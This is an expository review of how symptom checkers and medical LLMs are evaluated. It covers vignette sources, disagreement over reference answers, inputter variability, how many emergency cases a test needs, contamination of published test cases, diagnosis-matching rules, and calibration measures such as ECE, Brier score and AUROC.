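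Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, took their cases from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer medical questions. They downloaded 8,794 posts from two weeks in June 2023. A program drew posts at random, and the researchers kept those that fitted a quota for each kind of symptom, based on what people enter into a symptom checker. The 45 places included five for gynaecological problems, four for lumps and one for chest pain. The researchers corrected typing errors and standardised units but otherwise left the wording alone.

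The choice of cases changed the results. Compared with the 2015 vignettes, the odds of a correct triage answer were 1.5 to 2 times as high on the Reddit cases, depending on whether laypeople, symptom checkers or LLMs were answering. The odds of safe advice were 1.8 to 3.4 times as high, and errors leaned more towards over-triage. The ranking of the best checkers and models also changed, which matters to anyone using such a test to choose a product. However, the checker results on the older vignettes came from the 2020 rerun, while Kopka and colleagues collected their checker results in late 2023 and early 2024, so some of the difference may come from the checkers rather than the cases.

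The Reddit cases also leave out much real use. Kopka and colleagues excluded posts with too little detail for triage, posts that needed a picture, and posts about another person unless that person was an infant. Yet real users often send short, vague messages or, as in the Copilot data, ask about someone else. People with emergency symptoms such as crushing chest pain also seldom post on forums, and only two of the 45 cases were emergencies.

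*Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* describes a way to address the shortage of emergency cases. This German framework starts from all contacts with the country's on-call medical service, condenses similar ones into a single vignette, and weights each vignette by the number of contacts it represents. The researchers explicitly consider rare emergencies, because a random sample might contain few or none. The weights let an evaluator include many emergencies and still calculate a score for the usual mix of callers. However, these callers have already decided to contact a medical service, so they are a narrower group than chatbot users.

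### Who decides what is correct

A single answer key hides how much doctors disagree about urgency. El-Osta, Webber and colleagues (2022), in *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes in benchmarking*, used 139 vignettes from the Royal College of General Practitioners, the professional body for British family doctors. The college's group had supplied the answers, which classed 32 of the cases as urgent. Three other family doctors, who weren't shown these answers, classed 45, 38 and 83 as urgent.

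Part of the gap comes from different instructions. The college based its triage answer on the most likely disease, but the three doctors had to base theirs on the most severe disease they considered possible. If a patient with chest pain most likely has indigestion but could have inflamed rib cartilage or a heart attack, the patient may be able to stay at home under the college's rule but needs urgent care under the doctors' rule. But even under the same rule, one of the three doctors rated more than twice as many cases urgent as another did.

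El-Osta and colleagues then scored the Healthily symptom checker, whose maker funded the study. Its triage advice matched the college's answers in 43.3% of sessions, and matched the combined answers of the college and the three doctors in 61.9%. This increase is weaker evidence than the doctors' counts, because the number of sessions listed as having no triage advice fell from 127 to 14 between the two comparisons, even though changing the answer key can't change whether the checker gave advice. They do not explain the drop. If those sessions are excluded, the match rises only from 56% to 63%.

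Kopka and Feufel cite this study when they recommend two panels of physicians, which rate the cases independently and then discuss their differences until they agree. Two panels cost much more than the two physicians who set the answers for the audit and for the Reddit cases, but the evaluator learns how often a second group of competent doctors would have set a different answer. That figure should come from the ratings made before the discussion, because a confident doctor can persuade a panel to agree on a wrong answer. Both panels also need the same written rule about whether to go by the most likely disease or the worst plausible one. If they still disagree widely on a case, the evaluator can accept either answer or report the case separately.

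El-Osta and colleagues concluded that vignettes are largely unsuitable for comparing checkers, because a different panel could choose different correct answers. They recommend studies with real patients, in which the checkers are judged against a panel of physicians. Such studies would solve other problems, but the panel could disagree about real patients too.

Atypical presentations make it even harder to fix the correct answer. An older woman having a heart attack may report only nausea and tiredness, and a panel given only those symptoms could reasonably choose an ordinary appointment. Kopka and Feufel list atypical cases among the gaps in their framework, partly because it is hard to assign them a reliable reference answer. It helps to start from cases with a known outcome, such as the past triage errors used in *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related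 adverse events*.

### Dropping cases that do not discriminate

The next step in SCARF comes from exam design. If strong students tend to get a question wrong and weak students get it right, the question is a poor measure of ability. The item-total correlation detects this. For symptom checkers, a case has a positive correlation when the checkers that solve it also tend to solve the other cases of the same urgency. Kopka and Feufel advise removing cases with a correlation of zero or below. They also allow testers to remove cases that no checker solves, unless physicians can solve them and they are clinically plausible.

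An earlier study, *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research* (Kopka and Feufel, 2024), tried the method on the 45 Reddit cases with results from 13 symptom checkers. Six cases had a negative correlation. Removing them and restoring the balance of symptoms left 27 cases. The checkers' accuracy on these 27 correlated almost perfectly (0.995) with their accuracy on all 45.

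The result shows that a tester can do 40% less work and still rank checkers in nearly the same order. It also implies that the six bad cases had barely distorted the ranking. The correlation was bound to be high, though, because the 27 cases are part of the 45 and were selected using the same data.

A rule that removes cases because they correlate negatively with the others can discard important safety evidence. Suppose the checkers that are best at recognising heart attacks and strokes all miss a peritonsillar abscess, while a weaker one catches it because its developers added a question about swallowing saliva. The abscess case then correlates negatively with the other emergencies, so the rule removes it, and the tester would never learn that the best checkers share a dangerous gap. In the 2024 study, the reduced set for checkers kept only one of the two emergencies. A negative correlation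 is a good reason to check a case for ambiguous wording or a wrong reference answer, but an emergency with neither problem should stay in the set.

The method did not work for LLMs. Kopka and Feufel had results from five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which newer versions have long since replaced. All five models failed the same nine cases, and only six cases had a positive correlation. Kopka and Feufel advise keeping the full set of cases when testing LLMs.

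### Entering the cases

Two people can enter the same vignette and get different advice. *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers* (Meczner, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) measured this with 114 of the college's vignettes and the Healthily checker, whose maker employed most of the researchers. Three groups of three laypeople entered every case. The first group chose which symptoms to enter as the main complaint. The second was given the main complaint in plain English. The third was also given it, but had to decline any further symptom the vignette did not mention, except synonyms and broader terms. For a patient with knee pain, they could accept "pain in leg" but not "pain on walking".

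All three people in the first group named the same top disease in only 36 of the 114 cases, compared with 73 in the strictest group. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.72 for the top disease and from 0.51 to 0.71 for triage. Semigran and colleagues had reported a kappa of 0.9, but they checked only a sample of their cases.

Results were no more reliable when the same person repeated the test. When the first group entered the cases again about six months later, each person got the same top disease as before only about half the time. Healthily may have updated the checker, but people also entered the cases differently. The main complaint they entered matched their earlier one in meaning in only 32% to 57% of cases, depending on the person.

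Even under the strict protocol, the checker's accuracy was 43.9%, 50.9% or 57.0%, depending on who entered the cases. A study with one inputter would have reported only one of these figures, with no sign that the others were possible. Meczner and colleagues compared the sessions with the vignettes and found that all three people had entered the case faithfully for only 35 of the 114 vignettes. Some of the discrepancies were mistakes. Others arose because the inputter had no correct option, as when the checker required them to say whether a cough was dry or productive and the vignette mentioned only a cough.

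Kopka and Feufel recommend at least two inputters, a fixed protocol and a majority vote on the advice. Two inputters who disagree produce a tie, so in practice a majority vote needs three. Meczner and colleagues instead propose that wherever the results differ, someone who does not know the correct answer should compare each session with the vignette and count only the sessions that match it. They repeated the cases that nobody had entered faithfully and found an accuracy of 56.1%. This method separates the checker's own errors from typing and reading errors. Real users make those errors too, so the adjusted figure is a weaker guide to how the checker will perform at home.

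The two protocols also differ when the vignette doesn't mention a symptom. Under SCARF, the inputter answers "not sure", whereas the strict group at Healthily answered "no". If the unmentioned symptom is a cough, a "no" adds a finding that isn't in the vignette, and a checker that calculates probabilities will then rate strep throat as more likely.

A better solution is to give each case a fact sheet with answers to the questions a system is likely to ask. Kopka and Feufel say there is no standard way to produce one. They suggest interviewing the patients whose cases are used, then using AI to fill in further details based on those interviews. For a chatbot, the tester can script the opening message word for word and have the inputter answer only from the sheet.

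### How many emergencies a test needs

Suppose a checker gives the right advice in all 15 emergencies of a set like Semigran's. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of seeing no misses is (1 − p)¹⁵, which falls to 5% when p is about 18%. A perfect score on 15 emergencies therefore can't rule out, with one-sided 95% confidence, that the checker misses nearly one emergency in five.

| Emergencies tested, none missed | Highest miss rate still plausible |
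|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 45 | 6.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For larger sets, dividing 3 by the number of emergencies gives nearly the same answer. A developer who wants to show that a system misses fewer than 1% of emergencies therefore needs to test it on about 300 with no misses. If the system misses one, the test needs about 470. A system that misses 1 emergency in 200 is good enough to meet the 1% standard, but it would get through 299 emergencies without a miss only about 22% of the time.

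Published tests are far smaller. In *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers* (2025), 14 of the 51 cases were emergencies, and Ada recognised 13 of them for each of the two people who entered the cases. One miss in 14 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 30%. According to *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy*, evaluations have used from 3 to 400 cases, and there is no well-defined standard for how many are enough.

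Kopka and Feufel prefer a power analysis, which calculates the number of cases from the smallest difference the test has to detect. As a fallback, they set a minimum of 45 vignettes because one evaluator can write and enter that many in a reasonable time. That many cases allow only rough comparisons. For example, the best checker in the 2015 audit had a triage score of 78%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 91%.

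Realistic sampling makes the shortage worse. If 2 in 45 complaints are emergencies, as in the Reddit set, a tester would have to draw more than 6,700 complaints to collect 300 emergencies. It is more practical to collect emergencies deliberately and weight them by their real frequency in the overall score. The emergencies also have to differ from one another, because 300 versions of the same heart attack would not show how a chatbot handles meningitis. For the same reason, the audit's 31–37% interval is too narrow as a guide to new cases. It is about as wide as 770 unrelated cases would give, but the audit used the same 45 cases repeatedly.

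### Published cases and changing answers

An LLM's training data may include the test cases and their answers, since anything on the open web can end up there. A model that has learned the answers may score well without being any better at judging new patients. *Computer-assisted diagnosis*, an online appendix by the group behind the 2015 audit, prints all 45 vignettes with their diagnoses and urgency levels, along with versions reworded for ChatGPT. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers* did the same for a newer set of 400 vignettes and also put the physicians' answers online. The Reddit cases were public from the start. The problem affects current studies too, since the 2025 test of warning signs took 90% of its cases from earlier evaluations.

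Companies rarely disclose what they trained on, so it is hard to tell from outside how much a model's score rises because it has already seen the published cases. A tester can look for signs of memorisation by changing decisive details. In one of the 2015 cases, a 65-year-old woman with high blood pressure and mild heart failure has had a swollen, painful right leg for five days after a hospital stay, and the correct answer is a blood clot. If both legs have instead been swelling painlessly for two months, worsening heart failure becomes much more likely, and a model that still ranks a clot first may be repeating a memorised answer. It is safer to write new cases from recent complaints, keep them off the internet, and test through an account whose provider does not train on the conversations. If the published and private cases are equally difficult, a much lower score on the private ones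 would suggest memorisation.

Rewording old cases offers little protection and can introduce errors. To adapt cases for ChatGPT, the audit team removed test results and turned examination findings into things a layperson could notice. A girl whose abdomen was tense on examination became a daughter who "won't let me touch her abdomen". But the reworded version of a liver failure case left out the yellowing of the woman's eyes, which her husband could have seen. The team also found that ChatGPT, mostly in its version of 15 December 2022, gave different output for "What's wrong with me" and "What is most likely causing my symptoms". The final question therefore belongs in the protocol, with the same wording for every case.

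Fixing the wording does not remove the variation between runs. In their 2024 study, Kopka and Feufel put each case to each LLM once because they knew of no established way to handle this variation, and SCARF still lists it as an open problem. A majority vote, their method for combining results from different inputters, is unsuitable here because each user gets only one answer. If a tester enters the abscess case five times and the chatbot sends the patient to hospital four times but recommends fluids and rest once, the majority answer is correct, but at that rate one user in five would stay at home with an abscess.

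The tester can report both the share of all runs that gave unsafe advice and the number of cases in which at least one run did. Repeated runs do not add patients to the sample. For example, 20 runs of each of 15 emergencies produce 300 answers but still cover only 15 emergencies.

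## Measuring whether the right disease is on the list

The usual score for a disease list is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct disease is among the first k entries. Many papers use M1 and M3 to mean top-1 and top-3 accuracy.

The mean rank also reflects the correct disease's position on the list, but the tester has to decide what rank to give a miss. Suppose checker A lists the correct disease first in half the cases and misses it in the other half, while checker B always lists it fourth. If a miss counts as rank 6, A has the better mean rank, 3.5 against 4. If a miss counts as rank 11, A's mean rank is 6 and B's is better. Leaving out the misses, an easy mistake, gives A a perfect mean rank of 1. In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a model return the position of the correct disease for each of 1,511 symptom descriptions,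 or "not a number" if the disease was outside the top ten. Many statistics programs skip such entries when they calculate an average.

A points scale is another way to penalize an app for missing the correct disease. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Based Chatbots in Analyzing Orthopedic Pathologies* gave an app three points for listing the correct disease first, two for second, one for third and none if it was missing. This is equivalent to taking the mean rank and counting every miss as fourth place.

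Measuring precision and recall requires a reference list of all the diseases that physicians consider reasonable for the case. Precision is the share of the system's list that also appears on the reference list. Recall is the share of the reference list that the system included.

Coverage is the share of cases for which the system gives any disease list. Chatbots can lack coverage too. Fukuzawa and colleagues asked GPT-4 up to five times per case for the single most likely diagnosis. Given only the patient's history, it still gave no single answer in 2 of 30 cases, and they counted both as wrong. A user who asks only once would probably get an answer less often than they did.

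### When "chest infection" counts as pneumonia

Suppose a vignette describes a 58-year-old man with a fever, a cough that brings up phlegm, and pain when he breathes in. The reference diagnosis is pneumonia, and the physicians also consider acute bronchitis and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) reasonable. A checker returns this list:

1. Chest infection
2. Influenza
3. Pleurisy
4. Bacterial pneumonia
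5. Pulmonary embolism

A strict matching rule accepts the same disease, a synonym or a more specific form. A lenient rule also accepts an umbrella term, such as "chest infection", which covers both pneumonia and bronchitis.

| Measure | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | Miss | Hit |
| Top-3 | Miss | Hit |
| Top-5 | Hit | Hit |
| Rank of the correct disease | 4 | 1 |
| Precision | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
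| Recall | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The strict rule suits this case better. Bronchitis usually clears up without treatment, whereas pneumonia may need antibiotics the same day, so "chest infection" doesn't tell the man whether he might need treatment that day. In other cases, answers are counted as wrong under a strict rule for differences that don't matter to the user, such as the wrong bacterium in an ordinary stomach infection. A tester can settle many borderline cases in advance by asking whether the two names would lead to the same care.

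Fukuzawa and colleagues printed every answer GPT-4 gave, so anyone can rescore their test. Three physicians judged whether each answer matched the correct diagnosis, and an answer counted if two of them accepted it. They accepted "acute sinusitis" for a viral upper respiratory infection but rejected "viral upper respiratory tract infection" for acute pharyngitis, a sore throat. They also accepted two answers that named a group of diseases with examples, such as a tick-borne illness "such as Rocky Mountain spotted fever or ehrlichiosis". Had they rejected those two and the sinusitis answer, GPT-4's score from the history alone would have fallen from 23 to 20 out of 30 (67%). Had they kept all three and also accepted the sore-throat answer, *Campylobacter* for *Salmonella*, and "pain of the sting" for a bee sting, it would have risen to 26 (87%).

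Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) scored six LLMs under two rules in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Most of their cases came from published case reports. An exact match required the right code in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. An approximate match could also be a related code, a similar name or an accepted alternative diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced, first interviewed and examined simulated patients without seeing test results. Its first-choice diagnosis matched in about 17% of cases under the exact rule and 65% under the approximate one. Given the complete case, including test results, it scored 69% and 93%. The choice of rule mattered most before the model had test results, which is when a symptom checker works.

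### Why longer lists score better

If an answer counts as correct whenever the right disease is on the list, adding diseases to the end can't lower the share of correct answers. In the 2015 audit, that share rose from 34% when only the first disease counted to 58% when the first 20 did, but a list of 20 possible diseases is of little use to someone at home.

A symptom checker can score well without asking any questions. In the invented sore-throat example, 80% of patients had a viral infection, 15% had strep throat and 5% had glandular fever. A program that shows every patient those three names in that order has a top-1 accuracy of 80% and a top-3 accuracy of 100%, but it gives a patient with strep no reason to think she is more likely to have it than anyone else. Testers should therefore also score a fixed list of common causes for each complaint, because only the checker's improvement over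 that list comes from its questions.

Precision falls when a developer pads the list, so it helps to report precision and average list length alongside top-3 or top-5 accuracy. Safety makes precision harder to interpret, because a good list for chest pain may need to include a heart attack even when a pulled muscle is far more likely.

### Questionnaire checkers up to 2021

Wallace and colleagues reviewed ten studies that together covered 48 symptom checkers. Depending on the study, the checkers listed the correct disease first in an average of 19% to 38% of cases, and among the first three in 33% to 58%. Half the studies used real patients. All five studies that compared several checkers on the same cases found large differences between them. In one of these, on pain in the face and mouth, the share of cases with the correct disease listed first ranged from 0% to 38.5% between checkers.

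The review is good evidence that the questionnaire checkers of that period often missed the correct disease. It is weaker evidence of exactly how often, because the patients ranged from people in a hand clinic to emergency patients with HIV, and six of the ten studies had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. The newest study was from 2021, so none tested a current LLM.

*How accurate are digital symptom assessment apps for suggesting conditions* (Gilbert, Mehl and colleagues, 2020), one of the ten, was the most careful comparison of that generation. It tested eight apps and seven British general practitioners (GPs) on 200 vignettes. Ada Health, the maker of one of the apps, paid for the study, and all but one of the authors worked for the company, had contracts with it or held shares in it. An outside physician and two Ada employees wrote the cases, and three outside physicians set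 the reference diagnoses. Eight GPs who had never worked for Ada entered the cases in November and December 2019.

| App | Coverage | Top-3, all 200 cases | Top-3, cases with a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 99.0% | 70.5% | 71% |
| Buoy | 88.5% | 43.0% | 49% |
| K Health | 74.5% | 36.0% | 48% |
| Mediktor | 80.5% | 36.0% | 45% |
| WebMD | 93.0% | 35.5% | 38% |
| Babylon | 51.5% | 32.0% | 62% |
| Symptomate | 61.5% | 27.5% | 45% |
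| Your.MD | 64.5% | 23.5% | 36% |

The GPs averaged 82.1%. Babylon rises from sixth place to second in the last column, which divides top-3 accuracy by coverage. Gilbert and colleagues consider the score on all cases more useful to someone choosing an app, since it counts the patients the app turns away. The score on answered cases is fairer when an app has a clear, deliberate limit, such as accepting only adults. The reason an app gave no diseases also matters. Some apps didn't recognise the symptom or didn't cover mental health. Others withheld the list because the symptoms were severe, which may be right if the app sends the person to hospital instead.

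Companies and researchers can make accuracy look higher by choosing which patients to count. Gilbert and colleagues describe a study of Mediktor in a Spanish emergency department that reported a top-3 accuracy of 75.4%, counting only patients whose disease the app could name. The figure was 63.0% with all patients included.

Accuracy also varied with the source of the cases. About a third came from transcripts of calls to NHS Direct, a former nurse-led telephone line, and the study team wrote the rest. The GPs' top-1 accuracy was 15 percentage points higher on the team's cases, and Ada also did substantially better on them.

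### The 400-vignette benchmark and its second use

In 2024, Hammoud, Douglas and colleagues published a set of 400 vignettes in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers*. All six authors worked for Avey, a company in Qatar, and the six checkers they tested included Avey's own. The company's physicians based the cases on exam questions and medical websites, and at least five of seven outside doctors had to approve each case. Other doctors entered the cases into the checkers between November 2021 and January 2022.

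Avey came first, with a top-1 accuracy of 67.5% and a top-3 accuracy of 87.3%. Hammoud and colleagues mostly report the others' results as relative differences, which can be very large. Avey's top-1 accuracy was 2,968% higher than Babylon's, mainly because Babylon produced a disease list for only 34 of the 400 cases.

Converted back into top-3 accuracy, the results for the other checkers are close to those in Ada's study two years earlier, except for Babylon's. Ada scored about 71% (70.5% in its own study), Buoy 40% (43%), K Health 39% (36%) and WebMD 41% (35.5%), while Babylon fell from 32% to about 2.5%. A competitor thus confirmed Ada's result using different cases and doctors. These two studies don't offer the same confirmation of Avey's own lead, because Ada didn't test Avey.

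August AI, an Indian company, then reused the cases to test its chatbot, August. Bhatt, Ayyagari and Mishra (2024), in *A Scalable Approach to Benchmarking the In-Conversation Differential Diagnostic Accuracy*, had an LLM play each patient, with instructions to describe the worst symptom first, avoid medical terms and give information only when asked. August named the correct disease first in 327 of 400 cases (81.8%) and among its first two in 85.0%. The company's researchers did not report top-3 and top-5 accuracy because they think suggestions after the second add little clinical value.

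Hammoud and colleagues had accepted umbrella names and directly related diseases as matches, but Bhatt and colleagues used a stricter rule. Bhatt and colleagues rejected chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as a match for chronic bronchitis, and meningitis for a brain abscess, because the diseases only overlap or one includes the other. They still accepted a disease's cause as a match, such as gonorrhoea for urethritis. Yet they compared August's 81.8% with Avey's 67.5%, Ada's 54.2% and three doctors' scores, which Hammoud and colleagues had calculated under the looser rule.

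The stricter rule should have made August's lead smaller, so it can't explain the result. But other differences could have enlarged the lead. August's language model may have been trained on the published cases, and a simulated patient never forgets a symptom in the vignette. The comparison would have been much stronger if the same judges had rescored the older answers, which Hammoud and colleagues had also published.

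All three company studies ranked the company's own product first. Such figures can still be right, as Ada's case shows, but someone outside the company needs to repeat the test on cases the developers haven't seen.

### LLM results from 2025 and 2026

LLMs now put the correct disease first in most well-described written cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in the Diagnosis, Urgency Triage* (2026) tested three models, since replaced by newer versions, on 40 cases of eye emergencies. Claude Opus 4.1 was correct in 35 cases, ChatGPT-5 in 34 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 32. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals run from 74% to 95% for Claude and from 65% to 90% for Gemini, so the order is weak evidence that one model is better than another. None of the 120 answers scored zero on the study's graded scale, so all three models would have scored 100% if partly correct answers had counted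 as correct.

Breda and colleagues at Google report that the company's Gemini had a top-5 accuracy of 91.5% on 50 symptom-checker vignettes. Google's chatbots scored well below that with people describing their own symptoms. The gap is similar in clinics. *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.2, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference diagnosis in only 48% to 65% of 120 lung patients, even when given clinical data and chest X-rays.

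*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result. Researchers from Harvard and the hospital group Mass General Brigham tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The failure rate on questions about the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%, but the models' average accuracy across all types of question was 81% to 90%.

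Most of this contrast probably comes from the scoring. The questions asked the models to select every correct option, and a single omission or extra disease counted as a failure. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right in only 20% of questions and fail the other 80%. Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs settle on one answer too early and aren't ready to advise patients unsupervised. The models did do worse on the differential than on other questions, and that gap needs explaining. But a user whose disease is first on the list loses little if the fifth entry is missing, and the 80% failure rate doesn't measure how often the correct disease was absent. The models also ran with their optional reasoning settings off, which may have lowered their scores.

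The models did best on final diagnosis. By that stage the cases included examination findings and laboratory results, so those scores do not apply to someone typing symptoms at home.

### Whether the doctors had a fair chance

In the Ada study, the GPs questioned a physician who played the patient over the phone, then gave a main diagnosis and up to five others. Like a symptom checker, they had to find out what was wrong by asking. But the physician had led the writing of the cases and could have given hints without meaning to. Four of the seven GPs had once worked for Ada's telehealth service. Every GP beat every app at top-1, while Ada's top-3 and top-5 scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of several GPs.

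The three doctors in the Avey study read the cases on a web page and could not ask questions or consult references. They had the advantage of seeing the whole written history at once. But the physicians who entered the cases into the checkers also answered questions that the vignettes didn't cover, so Avey may have received information that the doctors could not request.

Avey also benefited from its longer lists. Its accuracy rose from 87.3% at top-3 to 90.0% at top-5, while the doctors' average rose only from 72.5% to 72.9%, which suggests that they seldom listed a fourth or fifth disease. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were nearly the same (54.6% for Avey, 55.3% for the doctors). Avey found more of the reference diseases (72.9% against 46.6%), but a smaller share of the diseases it listed were on the reference list (43.7% against 69.5%). In practice, doctors name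 the few diseases they intend to act on. The Babylon researchers handled list length better by allowing their algorithm only as many diseases per case as the doctor had listed.

Three doctors are also too few to represent the profession. Their top-1 scores were 49.7%, 61.3% and 72.5%, so Avey, at 67.5%, scored higher than two of them and lower than the third. August's claim to outperform the average clinician by 34.1% is based on the same three doctors. That figure is relative, and the absolute difference is about 21 percentage points.

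Breda and colleagues gave clinicians the transcripts of the chatbots' interviews and asked for a diagnosis. The chatbots' lists contained the correct disease significantly more often than the clinicians' did, though clinicians who were confident in their own list did about as well as the chatbots. This is a fair test of who interprets a given transcript better, but the clinicians could not ask their own follow-up questions.

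The people who judge the matches shouldn't know whose list they are reading. Unless a suggestion's wording was identical to the reference answer, Gilbert and colleagues sent it to a panel of physicians without naming its source. A further vote settled disagreements. Breda and colleagues also concealed the sources. In the study by Rao and colleagues, a single medical student scored each answer. A fixed answer key limits favouritism, but we can't tell from it how often a second scorer would have disagreed.

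### Checking an automatic rater

A panel can judge a few hundred lists, but large studies now produce many thousands. The review *Large Language Models for Disease Diagnosis* (2024) gives cost, time and subjectivity as the drawbacks of human scoring. Many researchers therefore use an automatic rater, an LLM that checks whether the system's list includes the reference diagnosis.

A report should print the rater's instructions in full because they contain the matching rule and determine what the score means. In *ClinicalMC* (2026), a test of clinical decisions, the rater gives each differential diagnosis a single score of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 that covers both its diseases and its supporting evidence. A patient would be much safer with a system that scores 75 in every case than with one that scores 100 in three quarters of cases and 0 in the rest, but the two have the same average.

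Clinicians check a rater by judging a sample of the same lists without seeing its decisions. Overall agreement is a poor summary because, if 90% of the lists contain the correct disease, a rater that accepts everything agrees with the clinicians 90% of the time. The tester needs both the share of true matches that the rater accepts and the share of non-matches that it accepts.

Suppose these are 95% and 20%. A checker with a true accuracy of 70% then scores 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 20%, or 72.5%. One with a true accuracy of 50% scores 57.5%. The rater flatters both, and it shrinks the gap between them from 20 points to 15. The tester can correct a score by subtracting the wrongly accepted share and dividing by the difference between the two rates:

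true accuracy = (score − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20)

The accuracy of the correction depends on which lists clinicians judge. If a checker is right in 90% of cases, a random sample of 200 lists contains about 20 non-matches, too few to estimate well how often the rater misjudges them. Clinicians should therefore judge extra lists that the rater rejected or found doubtful. They should also judge lists from every system in the comparison, since the rater may accept wrong lists more often from a system that hedges or uses broad terms. Having two clinicians judge the same lists shows how much clinicians normally disagree.

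Breda and colleagues developed their rater using clinicians' judgments on 517 conversations, then applied it to all 1,228 participants who had reported a diagnosis and to the general population sample. The top-5 accuracies of 77.7% and 72.6% therefore come from the rater. The paper's text gives the higher figure for the Fitbit users, but one of its tables reverses the two.

Evaluators also need to recheck a rater whenever its developer updates the underlying model. Otherwise, a change in the rater could look like an improvement in the symptom checker.

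## Checking whether the stated probabilities are right

Many symptom checkers show a likelihood beside each disease, which top-k accuracy does not take into account. *Diagnostic Performance of an App-Based Symptom Checker in Mental Disorders* (Hennemann, Kuhn and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Ada's app, which tells the user that 6 out of 10 people with these symptoms have a social anxiety disorder. One user who turns out to have something else does not show that this figure is wrong, since it implies that 4 out of 10 will, so testers can only check it on a large group.

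It is also unclear from the message which people the app is counting. According to Cedars-Sinai's *Tool Mechanism & Limitations 1*, the K Health checker's list shows how others with similar symptoms were diagnosed in the company's own data. K Health first trained its model on the records of two million members of an Israeli health plan, so a patient in Los Angeles may see a figure that partly reflects how doctors in Israel label an illness. Visiba Care, another vendor, starts from each disease's incidence in the user's country and adjusts it for age, sex, lifestyle and existing illnesses, but people who use a symptom checker are sicker than the country as a whole.

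A user who sees only "50%" also can't tell why the model is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes cases where the symptoms fit several diseases equally well from cases unlike anything the model handles reliably. The patient needs a test in the first case, and a clinician should take over in the second.

### Four measures on the same 100 diagnoses

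A reliability diagram is the most direct check of calibration. The tester groups the answers by stated probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots the share of right answers in each group against the group's average stated probability. A point on the diagonal means the probabilities in that group were well calibrated, and a point below it means they were overconfident.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between stated probability and observed accuracy, with each group weighted by its number of answers:

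ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − mean stated probability of group|

The Brier score doesn't require grouping answers by their stated probability. For each answer, the tester takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. The log score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the system gave to what happened.

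Suppose a checker gives 100 diagnoses, each with a stated probability of 80%, and 60 are correct. Its Brier score is 0.60 × 0.2² + 0.40 × 0.8², or 0.28. If the stated probability had been 60% each time, the score would have been 0.60 × 0.4² + 0.40 × 0.6², or 0.24. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point overstatement.

A third checker also gets 60 of the 100 cases right, but it states 90% for 50 cases and 30% for the other 50. It gets 45 of the first group right and 15 of the second.

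| Measure | 80% every time | 60% every time | 90% or 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Log score | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The last row, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. The second and third checkers are both perfectly calibrated, but only the third's probabilities help users judge which of its diagnoses to trust. A developer can reach an ECE of zero by showing the system's average accuracy beside every diagnosis, so a report that gives the ECE should also give a measure of ranking.

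The log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer stated at 80% scores 1.6, one at 99% scores 4.6, and one at 100% makes the whole average infinite. Chatbots sometimes state 100%, so testers usually have to cap the probabilities, and they should report the cap because it changes the score. The version of the Brier score described above runs from 0 to 1, while the version that covers every disease on the list runs from 0 to 2.

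Small samples make these checks unreliable, especially expected calibration error (ECE). Even if a chatbot is perfectly calibrated, the share of correct answers in a set of five stated at 80% will differ from 80% by 13 points on average. A tester needs about 250 answers stated at 80% to estimate their accuracy to within 5 points.

### The same evidence at two base rates

Probabilities that are calibrated on a test set stay calibrated in real use only if the disease is equally common in both. Suppose a user's answers have a likelihood ratio of 8, meaning they are eight times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. By Bayes' rule, the answers multiply the odds of the disease by 8. If the disease affects 10% of users, the odds go from 1:9 to 8:9, which is a probability of 47%. If it affects 1%, they go from 1:99 to 8:99, or about 7%.

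Serious disease is usually far more common in test sets than among real users. A third of the cases in the 2015 audit were emergencies, and the rates of rare diseases in the DDXPlus collection were raised on purpose. If a checker gives a 47% probability of a disease after a particular set of answers, that figure can look perfectly calibrated on a test set where one case in ten has the disease, yet be more than six times too high for users of whom one in a hundred has it.

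A tester who knows both base rates can correct for this by multiplying the stated odds by the ratio of the new starting odds to the old, here 1/11. The correction assumes that the evidence is equally strong in both groups, which is doubtful for textbook vignettes because their patients describe symptoms more typically and completely than real users do. It is safer to weight each test case by its frequency among users before drawing the diagram, or to collect outcomes from real users.

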